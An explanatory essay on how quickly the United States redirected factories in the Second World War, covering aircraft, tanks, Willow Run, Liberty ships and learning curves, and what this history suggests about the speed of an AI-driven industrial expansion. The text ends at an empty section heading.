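# Wartime industrial mobilisation: how fast states and firms redirect factories, and what this implies for AI-driven industry

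## What industrial mobilisation is and how its speed is measured

Industrial mobilisation is the rapid redirection of an economy's factories, materials and labour to one urgent purpose, usually war. The standard example is the United States in the Second World War. *Arsenal in Transition* (Wanek, 2026), a study of how the car industry converted to war work, reports that the Army built 35 tanks with hand tools between 1920 and 1935, and that American plants built 88,410 between 1940 and 1945. Governments have since tried something similar for masks and vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic, and for shells and drones after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

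The word "mobilisation" also covers calling up and deploying troops. In *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, Harrison (2026) distinguishes operational mobilisation, which deploys and sustains the forces a country already has, from strategic mobilisation, which raises spending, personnel and weapons production. Industrial mobilisation is the factory side of strategic mobilisation. It goes further than a surge, in which existing arms plants run at full capacity. In *Arsenal of Democracy*, Hacker (2025) treats mobilisation as necessary when demand exceeds what a surge can supply.

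Industrial mobilisation is slow relative to the emergencies that prompt it. Hacker reports that American planners and industrialists between the wars expected it to take 18 months, but it took several years. Cancian, Saxton and colleagues (2020) find in *Industrial Mobilization* that US forces did not have all their equipment until late 1943 or early 1944, although the Navy had begun to expand in the 1930s and France and Britain had placed large aircraft orders from 1938.

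### Where the extra output comes from

Extra output can come from idle capacity and longer hours, from conversion, from new construction, and from cuts in other uses.

Idle capacity is the quickest to use, because the plant and its tools already exist and the owner needs only workers, materials and more shifts. Economists use the term slack for idle workers, machines and materials that a new purpose can absorb without taking them from anything else. Harrison points out that half-full factories look wasteful in peacetime but are what a country wants when war comes. Cancian and colleagues calculated that American industry would take an average of 13.8 years at peacetime rates, and 8.4 years at surge rates, to replace its whole inventory of major weapons as of 2020. Running the existing lines harder therefore cut the wait by about two fifths, a useful gain but far smaller than the multiplication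 of output in the 1940s. In 1940 the arms industry had little slack. The Army estimated in the late 1930s that its arsenals could meet no more than 5 percent of wartime needs, and around 80 percent of their machine tools were more than 18 years old.

Conversion means changing an existing plant to make a different product. The building, power supply, workforce and engineers are already there, but the plant stops making its old product. According to Hacker, the United States entered the war with the world's largest reserve of convertible commercial capacity. Conversion worked best where the new product resembled the old one. For example, Wanek lists trucks, jeeps and small miscellaneous goods as products that came mostly from converted plants.

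There were hardly any existing plants to convert for explosives and ammunition, so the government paid for new construction, meaning plants built from scratch for the product. In July 1940 the whole American munitions industry could make 30 tons of smokeless powder and 12 tons of TNT a day, less than a tenth of what a single plant would later produce. Aircraft, tanks and warships needed both conversion and new construction. In October 1941 car companies planned to do 62 percent of their defence work in new government-funded plants and 38 percent in converted ones, so even the industry people most associate with conversion relied on new plants at first.

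Cutting civilian production frees steel, rubber, floor space and workers for weapons plants. Car makers were an obvious target because they consumed more steel, rubber, plate glass, nickel and lead in 1940 than any other civilian industry. By the end of 1942 the American government had about 60 orders in force that restricted nearly 1,000 consumer products. These cuts matter all the more because building new plants also takes large amounts of scarce resources. A new tank plant uses steel, labour and machine tools for many months before it produces any tanks.

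### Why a factory cannot simply make something else

A machine tool is a machine that cuts or shapes metal, such as a lathe, drill or milling machine. Machine tools are used to make weapons and other machines, including more machine tools. With a simple lathe, a skilled machinist can make almost any round part that fits in it. Mass production lowers costs by giving up that flexibility. A car plant may have one machine that drills all the holes in a particular engine block at once, and presses with dies shaped for one particular door. Such equipment is very fast at its one job but nearly useless for any other, so a factory that is very good at making cars may have few of the tools it needs to make anything else.

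Wanek notes that Ford had to design 8,128 new machine tools to produce aircraft engines. Chrysler needed over 7,000 for similar work, and late in 1943 its Chicago plant still had only three quarters of them. Tank production also required a different factory layout, and many car plants lacked the large reinforced buildings needed for heavy equipment.

How much of this was physically necessary is open to dispute. Early estimates of the share of car-industry capacity that could be converted to war work ranged from 15 to 50 percent, and the industry's own figures were at the low end. Car sales were recovering at the time, and defence contracts looked risky. The under-secretary of war later told a Senate committee that the companies had supplied inaccurate data, and the committee noted that the companies changed their view of what was convertible only after the government had made car production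 impossible. Wanek finds no direct evidence that the companies deliberately misled anyone. Still, a firm's claim that its machines suit only one product partly reflects what it wants to keep making.

Lead time is the time between placing an order and receiving the first usable output. For machine tools in the early 1940s, it was six to twelve months. About 200 small firms, averaging fewer than 100 employees each, made most American machine tools, and many feared that expanding would bankrupt them once the orders stopped. Lead times add up when they don't overlap. If a plant takes nine months to build and its tools take twelve to arrive, the total wait is twelve months if the owner orders the tools when construction starts, but twenty-one if the owner orders them when the building is finished. American contractors often ordered late, typically waiting until they had settled the main contract.

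Tools were one shortage among several. The bottleneck is the one input whose supply limits total output at a given moment. If each unit of the product needs fixed amounts a₁, a₂, a₃ of several inputs, and the amounts on hand are x₁, x₂, x₃, then

output = the smallest of x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, x₃/a₃.

A tank plant with engines for 100 tanks a month, armour plate for 140 and guns for 160 can make 100 tanks a month. Doubling the supply of engines raises output only to 140, because armour plate becomes the bottleneck, and adding enough plate raises it only to 160, the limit set by the guns. Money spent on anything except the current bottleneck does not raise output. Cancian and colleagues describe shortages of materials, machine tools or workers at every stage of American mobilisation, and Chrysler's president K. T. Keller recalled of his tank plant that "we never once had all of the machine tools and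 equipment" the schedule demanded. Harrison expects specialised suppliers, scarce skills and critical materials to limit a modern mobilisation more than final assembly does.

The formula's fixed proportions are a simplification, since manufacturers can sometimes swap one alloy for another or use more labour and fewer machines. Economists measure how readily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero in the tank example. A weaker version of the conclusion still holds in a model of automation by the economists Jones and Tonetti, which sets the elasticity between zero and one. Even an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite, because the remaining tasks, the "weak links", limit it.

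### Time, growth and share

The simplest measure of speed is the time to first output. In the First World War, American industry typically took 12 to 18 months to go from an initial artillery order to quantity production, and in the late 1930s a new aircraft took roughly two years from design to quantity production. France ordered $300 million worth of American planes and engines from 1938, but only a third of them had arrived when Germany attacked in the spring of 1940. The date of the first unit can be a poor guide to when useful numbers will follow. American plants had finished 64 six-ton tanks by the armistice of November 1918, and 799 by the end of March 1919.

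Time to peak is the time from a chosen start date until output stops rising, and it depends heavily on that date. American war production peaked in 1943–1944. That was more than three years after May 1940, when Germany invaded France and Congress began to release large sums, but about two years after the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The shorter figure leaves out the long period of orders, plant construction and tool-making before the attack.

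The growth factor, written g, is output in one year divided by output in the year before. It converts into a doubling time, the time in which output doubles if growth goes on at that pace. After T months output has risen by a factor of g^(T/12), and setting this equal to 2 gives

T = 12 · ln 2 / ln g.

If output triples in a year, g is 3 and the doubling time is 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or 7.6 months. For a span of several years, g is the total increase taken to the root of the number of years, so a ninefold rise over two years is also a g of 3. Production figures for 1941 and 1943 that Cancian and colleagues reproduce give the following values, on this arithmetic:

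| | 1941 | 1943 | g per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar sets | 800 | 11,500 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Artillery pieces | 10,918 | 98,387 | 3.0 | 7.6 |
| Naval ships launched | 53 | 414 | 2.8 | 8.1 |
| Tanks | 4,052 | 29,497 | 2.7 | 8.4 |
| Combat aircraft | 8,531 | 52,443 | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| Servicemembers | 1,801,998 | 9,045,102 | 2.2 | 10.3 |

The tank row is uncertain because the text of the same study dates the figure of 29,497 to 1944. If that date is right, the doubling time would be 12.6 months.

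A low starting level inflates the growth factor. American plants made 331 tanks in 1940, so g for the following year was 12.2 and the doubling time was 3.3 months, far shorter than any in the table. Yet annual output rose by only 3,721 tanks that year, compared with an average of about 12,700 in each of the next two. The doubling time for 1940–1941 also depends heavily on the 1940 figure. If the plants had made 1,000 more tanks in 1940, a number they built in less than a fortnight in 1943, it would have been 7.5 months. A high starting level lowers the growth factor, as the bottom row shows. Harrison calls it perhaps the most important lesson of American mobilisation that a country can draft recruits much faster than it can equip them. Yet military personnel have the lowest growth factor in the table, because the armed forces already had 1.8 million people in 1941.

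The share of national output that goes to the urgent purpose avoids this problem because it measures the effort relative to the whole economy. American defence spending reached 13 percent of GDP in the Civil War, 16 percent in the First World War, 43 percent in the Second and 14 percent in the Korean War. Harrison estimates from a thin historical record that the practical ceiling is roughly 35 to 45 percent. Ukraine's share was 37 percent in 2023.

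Redirection can produce fast growth only until the share of the economy going to the favoured goods reaches its ceiling. In the 1930s American defence spending was about 1 to 1.5 percent of GDP. Getting from there to 43 percent takes about five doublings, which at 7.6 months each would take a little more than three years. After that, output of the favoured goods can rise only if the whole economy grows or each unit takes less work. The second happens through the learning curve, which is the fall in labour or cost per unit as the total number of units made rises.

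### The two questions about AI

Countries have rarely redirected a whole industrial economy deliberately and abruptly except in war, so writers on AI who want to know how fast it could happen look to the 1940s. Forecasters can also check their models against the period's dated orders, yearly output counts and detailed accounts of what delayed production.

These writers want to forecast the industrial explosion, the hypothesised fast growth of physical production once AI and robots can replace human labour, including in making more robots. *The Industrial Explosion*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, divides it into three stages: AI directs human workers, then autonomous robot factories build more of themselves, then production shifts to nanotechnology. A version posted to an online forum puts the gain from AI-directed human labour alone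 at tenfold within a few years. That means doubling every 10.8 months if the gain takes three years, or every 18 months if it takes five. Binder (2026) infers from standard data on US industry, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. Most economists, by contrast, expect AI to add a few percentage points of growth at best. At 3 percent annual growth, an economy doubles in about 23 years.

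Output of radar sets and tanks doubled in ten or twelve months, as in the table, by drawing on an economy many times larger than either industry. In an industrial explosion, the whole economy would have to double that fast, with no larger economy to draw on.

The wartime cases are therefore most relevant to the run-up to such growth, and to whether firms and governments would quickly turn existing industry to AI hardware and robots. The second part of an online series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, gives a reason to doubt that they would. Today's American economy makes more consumer goods and services, and less machinery and raw metal, than an economy built for maximum growth would, and each sector can expand only as fast as its installed capacity and the demands of other growing sectors allow. This is the machine-tool problem of 1941 on a larger scale. The American government could also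 order an end to car production in 1942, whereas a demand shock (a sudden, large rise in the quantity that buyers want) has to work through prices.

The other question is whether, once AI has taken over industry, its owners could quickly switch it to another purpose, such as making arms. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast conversation, discusses whether one leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. A lead in robots or data centres would matter much more in a war if the same factories could soon be making missiles. Whether they could depends on how far robots that can do many jobs replace machines that do only one, and on which lead times AI can shorten. A robot arm may need only new software to weld a different part, but a die made to stamp one door can't stamp a different part.

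## American car plants turned to aircraft and tanks, 1940–1944

The United States had tried to turn its industry to war once before, in 1917, but most of the weapons came too late. The war in Europe was 32 months old when Congress declared war, and American firms had been filling British and French orders. Even so, Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, finds that American ground and air forces fought largely with French and British munitions. Only 64 American tanks were ready by the armistice. Long lead times explain much of this. At the usual 12 to 18 months, guns ordered in April 1917 would have arrived in large numbers between April and October 1918, and the fighting stopped that November.

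In 1920 Congress made the Assistant Secretary of War responsible for planning the next industrial mobilisation, and Army officers later surveyed some 20,000 plants and earmarked about half of them for particular munitions. This planning seems to have helped with guns and ammunition. *How the Arsenal of Democracy Can Get Back On Its Feet* (Hacker, 2025) notes that over 90 percent of wartime ordnance contracts went to firms the Army had surveyed, though the Army had presumably surveyed the firms most likely to win contracts anyway. Winchester judged that its pre-war dealings with the Army shortened the expansion of rifle production by a year.

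The plans helped much less with aircraft. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history edited by Craven and Cate, the planners had assumed a far smaller air force. Until July 1940 the law also required the Air Corps, the Army's air arm, to take competitive bids, so it could not just place orders with the firms it had picked. The Army could use small trial contracts to teach firms to make an unfamiliar product, but the aircraft makers opposed giving such contracts to car companies because they feared future rivals. The War Department deferred to the aircraft makers until 1940.

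### Foreign orders and the 1940 programme

British and French orders started the expansion of American aircraft production. Between the spring of 1938 and September 1939 the two countries ordered more than 1,500 American planes, mostly trainers and obsolescent types. In March 1940 President Roosevelt let them buy the newest models too. This delayed deliveries to the Air Corps, but its commanders accepted that because foreign money would enlarge factories the Air Corps could use later. After France fell, Britain took over the French orders, and by the autumn its planned purchases totalled more than 14,000 planes.

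By February 1941 the two countries had committed $123 million to extending American aircraft plants and speeding up production. Their orders had roughly quadrupled American capacity to make aircraft engines, mostly before the United States began its own enlarged programme in June 1940. The official history estimates that this brought peak production forward by as much as a year. This estimate is a historian's judgement, but the plant timings below make it plausible.

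The American programme began on 16 May 1940, when Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes a year. The industry could then make at most 15,000. Congress voted money quickly, but on 28 June it also lowered the ceiling on aircraft profits from 12 to 8 percent of cost, and the manufacturers refused to sign contracts. They also wanted to write off new plants against tax over five years instead of the sixteen to twenty under existing rules, because the emergency might be short. Seven weeks after Congress had appropriated $400 million for 4,000 planes, the War Department had signed contracts for 33. In early October Congress replaced the profit ceiling with a tax on excess profits and granted the five-year write-off, so the argument over terms took more than three months.

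### The car makers hold back

William Knudsen, who had left the presidency of General Motors to run the government's production effort, explained in August 1940 that car companies were not getting aircraft orders because the War Department planned to convert their plants only if war came. The companies were content with that because they were having their best period since 1929. Henry Ford refused to build the British Merlin aircraft engine because some of the engines would go to Britain, and Packard took the contract.

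Competition also discouraged the car companies from converting their plants. A firm that stopped making cars while its rivals continued would have lost customers to them, and by early 1941 officials had concluded that no company would convert unless all the others did. They therefore gave the companies new plants and tools, which left capacity idle elsewhere in the industry. An Air Corps general complained that General Motors, Ford and Chrysler insisted on new facilities while machines stood idle at weaker firms such as Willys-Overland.

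In December 1940 Walter Reuther, a leader of the car workers' union, argued that half of the industry's capacity was idle. By pooling machine tools under a board that included labour, he said, it could build 500 fighters a day without making fewer cars. The companies replied that only 10 to 15 percent of their machine tools could make munitions, but by June 1942 they had converted 66 percent, so Reuther was much closer on that point. But the Air Corps was short of bombers and already had, or could easily get, enough capacity for fighters. Mass production on that scale would also have meant freezing the 1940 fighter designs, which combat soon made obsolete. The claim that car output could continue in full also looks doubtful, since the industry used 18 percent of the country's steel and half of its rubber in 1939.

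The need for those materials eventually forced the government to act, and in May 1941 it ordered a 20 percent cut in car output for the model year beginning that August. Because it based the cut on output over the previous twelve months, the companies spent the summer stockpiling steel and building as many vehicles as they could. In August the government and the companies agreed on a cut of 43.4 percent, spread over the year. Knudsen had resisted deeper cuts because existing defence orders could not employ all the workers who would lose their jobs. The value of the industry's munitions rose from $142 million in 1940 to $933 million in 1941, but the 1941 total was only a quarter of the value of its cars and trucks. More than half of that total was motor vehicles and parts, which needed little conversion.

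After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the government halted all production of passenger cars and light trucks from 31 January 1942. The order applied to every company, so none could lose customers to a rival that was still making cars.

### Output and its peak

Most of the American mobilisation came after Pearl Harbor. Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that barely 5 percent of the real defence spending of 1940–1945 had taken place by December 1941. American plants built 300,000 or more aircraft in those years, but only one in twelve had been built by then, and few of these were large bombers.

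American factories made 921 warplanes in 1939, according to Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes*, and about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940, according to General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020). Field's one in twelve implies about 25,000 by the end of 1941, and so roughly 19,000 in that year. In 1944 the factories made 96,318. A count of aircraft treats a small trainer and a four-engine bomber as equal, so contemporaries preferred to add up the weight of the airframes. The two measures give quite different speeds:

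| Output | Period | Increase | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft, number | 1940–1941 | 3.2-fold | 7 |
| Military aircraft, number | 1941–1944 | 5.1-fold | 15 |
| Military aircraft, number | 1940–1944 | 16-fold | 12 |
| Airframes, weight | 1940–1944 | 41-fold | 9 |
| Combat engines, horsepower | 1940–1944 | 29-fold | 10 |

The weight and horsepower rows show minimum increases, because *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives rises of "more than" 4,000 percent for weight and 2,800 percent for horsepower. The average airframe was therefore more than two and a half times as heavy in 1944 as in 1940.

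Tank output rose from 331 in 1940 to a peak of 29,497, with tanks coming from both new and converted factories. Chrysler built a new tank plant, the Detroit Arsenal, and began making tanks there before the walls were up, with a steam locomotive heating the building through the winter. General Motors made tanks at its Cadillac factory. As Baime describes in *How Detroit Factories Retooled During WWII to Defeat Hitler* (2020), Chrysler avoided developing a new tank engine by joining five of its six-cylinder car engines into one.

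Aircraft accounted for nearly a quarter of all American munitions spending, and at their peak cost as much as a tenth of pre-war GDP. Government purchases, military and civilian, rose from 9 percent of GDP at the start of the war to 44 percent in 1945 and fell to 16 percent by 1948, according to Ilzetzki (2023), *Learning by Necessity*. The rest of the economy shrank far less than these shares suggest, because total output grew by 52 percent between 1939 and 1944. If 1939 output is 100, then 1944 output is 152, and subtracting the 43 percent that went to defence leaves 87, compared with about 99 in 1939. Civilian uses therefore fell by roughly an eighth, but consumer spending rose, which Gropman notes happened in no other country at war.

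Slack in the economy explains part of that growth, although economists disagree about how long the slack lasted. Gropman counts five million Americans still out of work at the end of 1941. Ilzetzki, relying on estimates by Gordon and Krenn, describes an economy already close to full employment, with no spare capacity left. Most of the growth in aircraft output came after 1941, so if Ilzetzki is right, slack can't account for most of the rise.

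Field dates the peak of economic mobilisation to November 1943, and the aircraft plants had their best month in March 1944, when they made more than 9,000 planes. They could have made more, but the armed forces cut their aircraft programmes during 1944, and employment in the Army's aircraft plants fell by more than 20 percent. The timing of the peak therefore partly reflects when the armed forces had enough, and output would probably have peaked higher in a longer war.

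### Who paid for the factories, and how long they took

Most of the new output came from buildings that had not existed in 1939. Factories making airframes, engines and propellers had 13 million square feet of floor space in January 1940, 25 million a year later and 175 million in December 1943. The government paid 89 percent of the $3.84 billion invested in aircraft plants between 1940 and 1945. The Defense Plant Corporation, a federal body, typically built a factory and leased it to a private company, which carried little of the risk that orders would stop.

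New assembly plants produced more than 35 percent of airframe weight between 1940 and 1944, while twelve major pre-war plants, after large extensions, produced more than half. Most engines came from new plants. At the end of 1944 the government owned about 55 percent of the facilities producing for the Army Air Forces, the wartime successor of the Air Corps. Government funding could be wasteful, as with a factory in New Orleans that cost over $23 million and produced only two transport planes before the war ended.

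The car industry's existing buildings and tools mattered less than the popular story suggests, at least for aircraft. Packard made its Merlin engines in a disused plant, and Ford, Buick, Studebaker and Chevrolet built new plants. Only about a tenth of the tools Ford needed for aircraft engines already existed at its main works. The 66 percent of machine tools that the industry converted by June 1942 includes those used for trucks and other munitions much closer to cars. The car companies mainly contributed managers and engineers who understood mass production. They made more than half of all aircraft-engine horsepower as licensees of the established engine firms, but outside the aircraft industry only Ford and one division of General Motors assembled whole aircraft on a large scale.

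The official history also records how long the plants took. The averages below run from the start of the work, and to full operation unless the table gives another end point:

| Task | Months |
|---|---|
| New aircraft assembly plant, to first acceptable plane | 18 |
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 |
| New engine plant | 23 |
| Car-engine factory converted to aircraft engines | about 23 |
| Extension of a working aircraft plant, to its new schedule | about 21 |
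| Working plant switched from one type of plane to another | 28 |

Across all kinds of facility, converting a plant was usually faster than building a new one. Converting an engine factory saved almost no time, however, because its special machinery took about as long to make as a new plant took to build. Switching between types of plane took 28 months, but the old type normally stayed in production while the plant prepared for the new one.

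New plants took an average of 31 months to reach full operation, which explains why output rose when it did. Companies signed the contracts for four new bomber assembly plants in February and March 1941, and 31 months from March 1941 is October 1943, a month before Field's peak. At the same average, a plant begun the day after Pearl Harbor would have reached full operation in July 1944. On 7 December 1941, none of the new combat-plane factories authorised since June 1940 had delivered a plane. Production through 1942 relied on the existing plants, which had been extended with British, French and early American money.

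### The machine-tool shortage

Machinery and equipment took 61 percent of the money spent on the Army's aircraft facilities, and buildings took 35 percent. Machine tools were the largest single item, and buyers waited six to twelve months for them.

The government shortened the wait by letting manufacturers order tools early. In August 1940, while the dispute over profits still held up the main contracts, the War Department authorised aircraft makers to buy tools, dies and fixtures. The government also carried the financial risk, because it owned much of the equipment. Officials rationed machine tools before Pearl Harbor, when they controlled few other goods, using the priority ratings described in a later section. The end of car production then freed the industry's own machines.

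National surpluses of machine tools appeared in 1942 and were substantial by the middle of 1943. Individual plants could still be short of tools, because special-purpose machines were not interchangeable. Chrysler's engine plant in Chicago, which had as much floor area as the entire American aircraft-engine industry at the beginning of 1941, was still short of tools late in 1943.

In December 1942 General Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, told his staff that four of the new assembly plants were working at 20 percent of capacity or less. The buildings were ready, but shortages of materials, workers and competent management were now limiting production.

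### Willow Run

Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, near Ypsilanti, Michigan, was the most famous attempt to build aircraft the way Detroit built cars. In the autumn of 1940 the Air Corps needed far more four-engine B-24s than their designer, Consolidated, could make, so it arranged for Ford to produce 100 sets of parts a month, which Consolidated and Douglas would assemble at new plants in Texas and Oklahoma. Construction began in the spring of 1941. Within months the government wanted many more heavy bombers and enlarged the plant by about 200 percent, to make 150 sets of parts and 200 complete planes a month.

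Ford had to redraw the whole B-24 before its assembly line could run properly. When Charles Sorensen, its head of production, visited Consolidated in San Diego, he saw workers fitting each plane together individually. Drawings existed for only about 80 percent of the aircraft, and some contradicted each other, but skilled workers could manage because they knew what was missing. An assembly line needs parts that fit without adjustment, so Ford turned 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 that inexperienced workers could follow.

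Car makers settle a model before they build the tools for it, but aircraft designs kept changing because combat units constantly reported that they needed better guns, armour or engines. As a compromise, the armed forces let factories build standard planes and then flew them to separate modification centres for alterations. This kept the changes from disrupting the assembly lines, but it took far more labour. A part that took minutes to install in the factory could take hundreds of hours on a finished aircraft, and the centres absorbed somewhere between a quarter and half of the labour that went into military planes.

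Companies throughout the industry also struggled to find and keep workers. Airframe makers employed 59,000 people in 1940 and 939,000 in 1943, and they lost workers to the armed forces while training new ones. Women came to make up about 40 percent of the aircraft workforce. Manufacturers divided the work into simpler steps, redesigned tools such as the rivet gun so that one person could handle them, and tried to reduce absenteeism and turnover by improving working conditions.

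Willow Run produced almost nothing for two years, and at one point the government considered taking it over. By the spring of 1944 it was finishing a bomber every 63 minutes, according to *When America Built a Bomber Every Hour* (2026), a post on MiGFlug's commercial blog. Baime dates the hourly rate to 1945, but the earlier date fits better with Army records, which rank the plant first in the country by airframe weight produced in 1944.

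The rate of one bomber every 63 minutes must describe the line running at its best. Kept up day and night for a year, it would have produced more than 8,300 planes, and Ford made 8,685 in the whole war. No full year came near that rate. Ford's total also includes planes shipped as parts, and only about 6,800 were delivered complete.

Ford took about three years from the start of construction to reach the hourly rate, compared with an average of 31 months for a new assembly plant. So it was slower than many established aircraft makers, despite knowing more about mass production than any of them. The method eventually worked, and the finished line used very little labour per plane, but by then the Army wanted the larger B-29.

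### Did the war make factories more productive?

Stories like Willow Run's have long supported the view that American industry learned to produce more efficiently because of the war. Boeing needed more than 140,000 hours of labour to assemble a B-17 bomber in 1941 and fewer than 20,000 in 1944. Economists took such learning curves as evidence that making more of something raises productivity, and based theories of growth on them.

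The correlation between experience and productivity does not by itself show that experience made plants more productive, because procurement officers sent orders to the plants they expected to deliver. Ilzetzki found that a production line's total output by May 1945 correlated strongly with its productivity 16 months earlier, which may be because efficient plants received more work.

To get round this, he assembled monthly reports that every aircraft manufacturer had to file with the Army, covering 61 plants and 83 models. The reports give the hours of direct labour, including subcontractors' work, that went into the last plane each line delivered that month. They also give the floor space in use, which he treats as a measure of capital. He then needed changes in orders that were unrelated to a plant's own efficiency. For a line making bombers, he used the number of bombers that all other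 American plants built that month. He argues that military strategy determined the mix of bombers, fighters and transports, and that officials considered the efficiency of individual plants only when they divided the orders within each type.

Ilzetzki estimates that each 1 percent rise in demand for a production line, relative to other lines, increased its output per hour by about a third of a percent within a year. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, rose by a similar amount. The effect was larger in plants whose machines were already running long shifts at the start of the war, where labour productivity rose 60 percent more than in less busy plants and total factor productivity rose twice as much. Ilzetzki calls this learning by necessity, because a plant that can't meet demand by adding shifts has more to gain from changing how it works.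 The busy plants moved about 10 percent of their production hours to outside suppliers within six months of a rise in demand, were better at keeping workers, and seem to have been more ready to adopt line production.

Field, in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, a book of 2022, argues that productivity in manufacturing as a whole went down. He blames the abrupt change in what factories made, together with shortages such as the loss of natural rubber. He compares 1941 with 1948, since both were years of mostly civilian production with meaningful prices, and uses the standard formula

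productivity growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labour growth.

Output grew only 0.6 points a year faster than the labour term. Capital, including government-owned plants, grew by 6.75 percent a year, and subtracting its 2.0-point contribution leaves productivity falling by 1.4 percent a year, after rising by 3.05 percent a year between 1929 and 1941. Field's 2023 article *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* gives a steeper fall of 5.1 percent a year for 1941–1945, or about 18 percent in total.

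Much of the measured decline in productivity between 1941 and 1948 comes from counting government-owned plant, such as bomber factories that had little use in 1948. Field estimates that this plant added 8 percent to private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 32 percent in 1948. Leaving it out of both years lowers annual capital growth by 2.9 percentage points and raises productivity growth to about −0.5 percent a year, still far below the growth of the 1930s.

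Field acknowledges that the wartime figures are less reliable. About 40 percent of manufacturing output in 1944 was munitions, which had no ordinary market price. A B-29 cost on average about three times as much as a B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, bomber prices had not risen, but if it was worth only two, a third of its price was inflation and productivity was correspondingly lower. Wartime statisticians lacked the data to tell which was true and assumed that munitions prices were flat. Rockoff, introducing a symposium on the book, *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, finds the argument persuasive, while the economist Robert Gordon remains sceptical.

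Most of Ilzetzki's and Field's findings are compatible. Suppose an hour of work yields $2 of cars, and an hour spent on aircraft yields 80 cents at first and $1.60 after two years of learning. Productivity in aircraft has doubled, but if 40 percent of the hours have moved from cars to aircraft, the average hour yields $1.84, less than the original $2. When the plant changes to a new model, the yield per hour drops again. Ilzetzki's method compares production lines with one another in the same month, so it can't detect a decline that affected all of them, such as one caused by material shortages. He covers a single industry, and his count of hours leaves out work at the modification centres.

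Across aircraft production as a whole, hours and floor space rose about 2.5-fold from January 1942 to the peak, while the number of planes rose 3.5-fold, so each unit of input yielded about 40 percent more aircraft. Measured by weight, the gain was much larger. Field doesn't deny such gains, but he also describes hoarding, stoppages and shortages elsewhere in manufacturing, at a time when speed mattered far more than efficiency.

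Ilzetzki and Field disagree more seriously about how much of the wartime learning lasted. Ilzetzki finds that plants with large wartime output took out more patents in the following decade, provided they had been working close to capacity, which suggests that some of the learning survived. Field argues that most of it concerned particular products, most of which the country stopped making soon after the war or even before it ended. Patents are weak evidence against him, since a firm can patent more without making anything more cheaply.

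## Liberty ships and synthetic rubber in the United States, 1941–1945

Aircraft makers in 1940 had working factories to extend, but cargo shipbuilding and synthetic rubber had far less to build on. American yards had launched few cargo ships between the early 1920s and the late 1930s, and the country made only 230 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941, according to the journal American Affairs. Nearly all the capacity the war required in both industries therefore came from new construction. By mid-1943 the fastest new shipyard was launching a freighter from each slipway every 17 days, but the rubber plants made little more than a third of what the government wanted that year.

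### A British design and new American yards

The Liberty ship descended from a British freighter. In September 1940, as German submarines sank merchant ships by the dozen, Britain sent a few shipbuilders across the Atlantic with drawings and permission to buy sixty ships. Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade* traces the American design to that visit. The ship was plain and slow, with an old-fashioned steam engine that many engineering firms could make. Builders didn't have to wait for designers, and Henry Kaiser's yard in Richmond, California, completed some ships while the yard itself was still under construction.

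Shipbuilders assemble a hull on a slipway, a sloping berth that holds one hull at a time. According to *Liberty Ships Part 3*, from the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the time each hull spent there was usually the bottleneck. Prefabrication shortened that time by letting other crews build large sections of the next hulls elsewhere while one crew joined up the current hull. Cranes then lifted the sections into place. Maritime Reporter (2014), a trade magazine, describes Kaiser's yards as assembly plants for thousands of components that other factories had already put together.

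A yard with ten slipways launches 43 ships a year if each hull occupies a slipway for 85 days. At 17 days it launches 215, as many as a yard with fifty slipways would at the slower pace. Oregon Shipbuilding reached 17 days in mid-1943, and the average yard cut the time a hull spent on the slipway by 80 percent between its first round of ships and its tenth. The most famous ship, the *Robert E. Peary*, is less informative because the Richmond yard built it as a propaganda exercise, launching it less than five days after laying the keel but using far more prefabrication and labour than a normal ship got.

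Kaiser hired people with no shipbuilding skills, trained them in schools at the yards, and had them weld hulls instead of riveting them. Labour per ship fell steeply. According to ATD (2005), an association for workplace trainers, the first Liberty ship from the Calship yard in California took 1.73 million hours, and the fastest, about three years later, took 406,000. The average ship over the whole programme took 592,000 hours and 6,850 tons of steel, according to Maritime Reporter.

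Between December 1941 and December 1944, the labour needed to build a Liberty ship fell by 55 percent, so output per hour of work rose by 122 percent. ATD puts the gain at over 40 percent a year, which is roughly the total rise divided by three. Compounded, the rate was about 30 percent a year, in an economy where output per hour normally grew by 2 or 3 percent a year.

### The learning curve

Economists usually describe such a fall with the learning curve. If the first ship takes *a* hours, then ship number *x* takes

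hours = a · x^(−b),

where b measures how fast the yard learns. Every doubling of x multiplies the hours by 2^(−b). If each doubling cuts labour by 20 percent, 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is 0.32. The second ship then takes 80 percent of the labour of the first, the fourth takes 64 percent, and the eighth takes 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent. Calship's fastest ship took 23 percent of the hours of its first, a level that this curve reaches at about the ninetieth ship.

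The second ship takes a fifth less labour than the first. Going from the hundredth to the two-hundredth saves less than a twentieth of the first ship's labour, although it takes a hundred more ships. Labour per unit in a new industry therefore falls quickly in the first months, when cumulative output doubles every few weeks, and much more slowly after a year or two.

Time on the slipway fell by 80 percent over ten rounds, or 3.3 doublings. That is 38 percent per doubling, faster than a 20 percent learning curve. But this measure exaggerates what the yards learned, because welding sections in a workshop still takes labour. Moving that work off the slipway only lets more of it happen at once.

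The formula also can't show why the hours fell. It fits equally well whether workers and managers improved with experience or something else improved as more ships were built. This matters when planning a mobilisation, because early orders make later units cheaper if the gains come from experience. If the gains come from cranes and welding machines, the planner has to order those too and wait for them to arrive.

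### Capital, haste and cracked hulls

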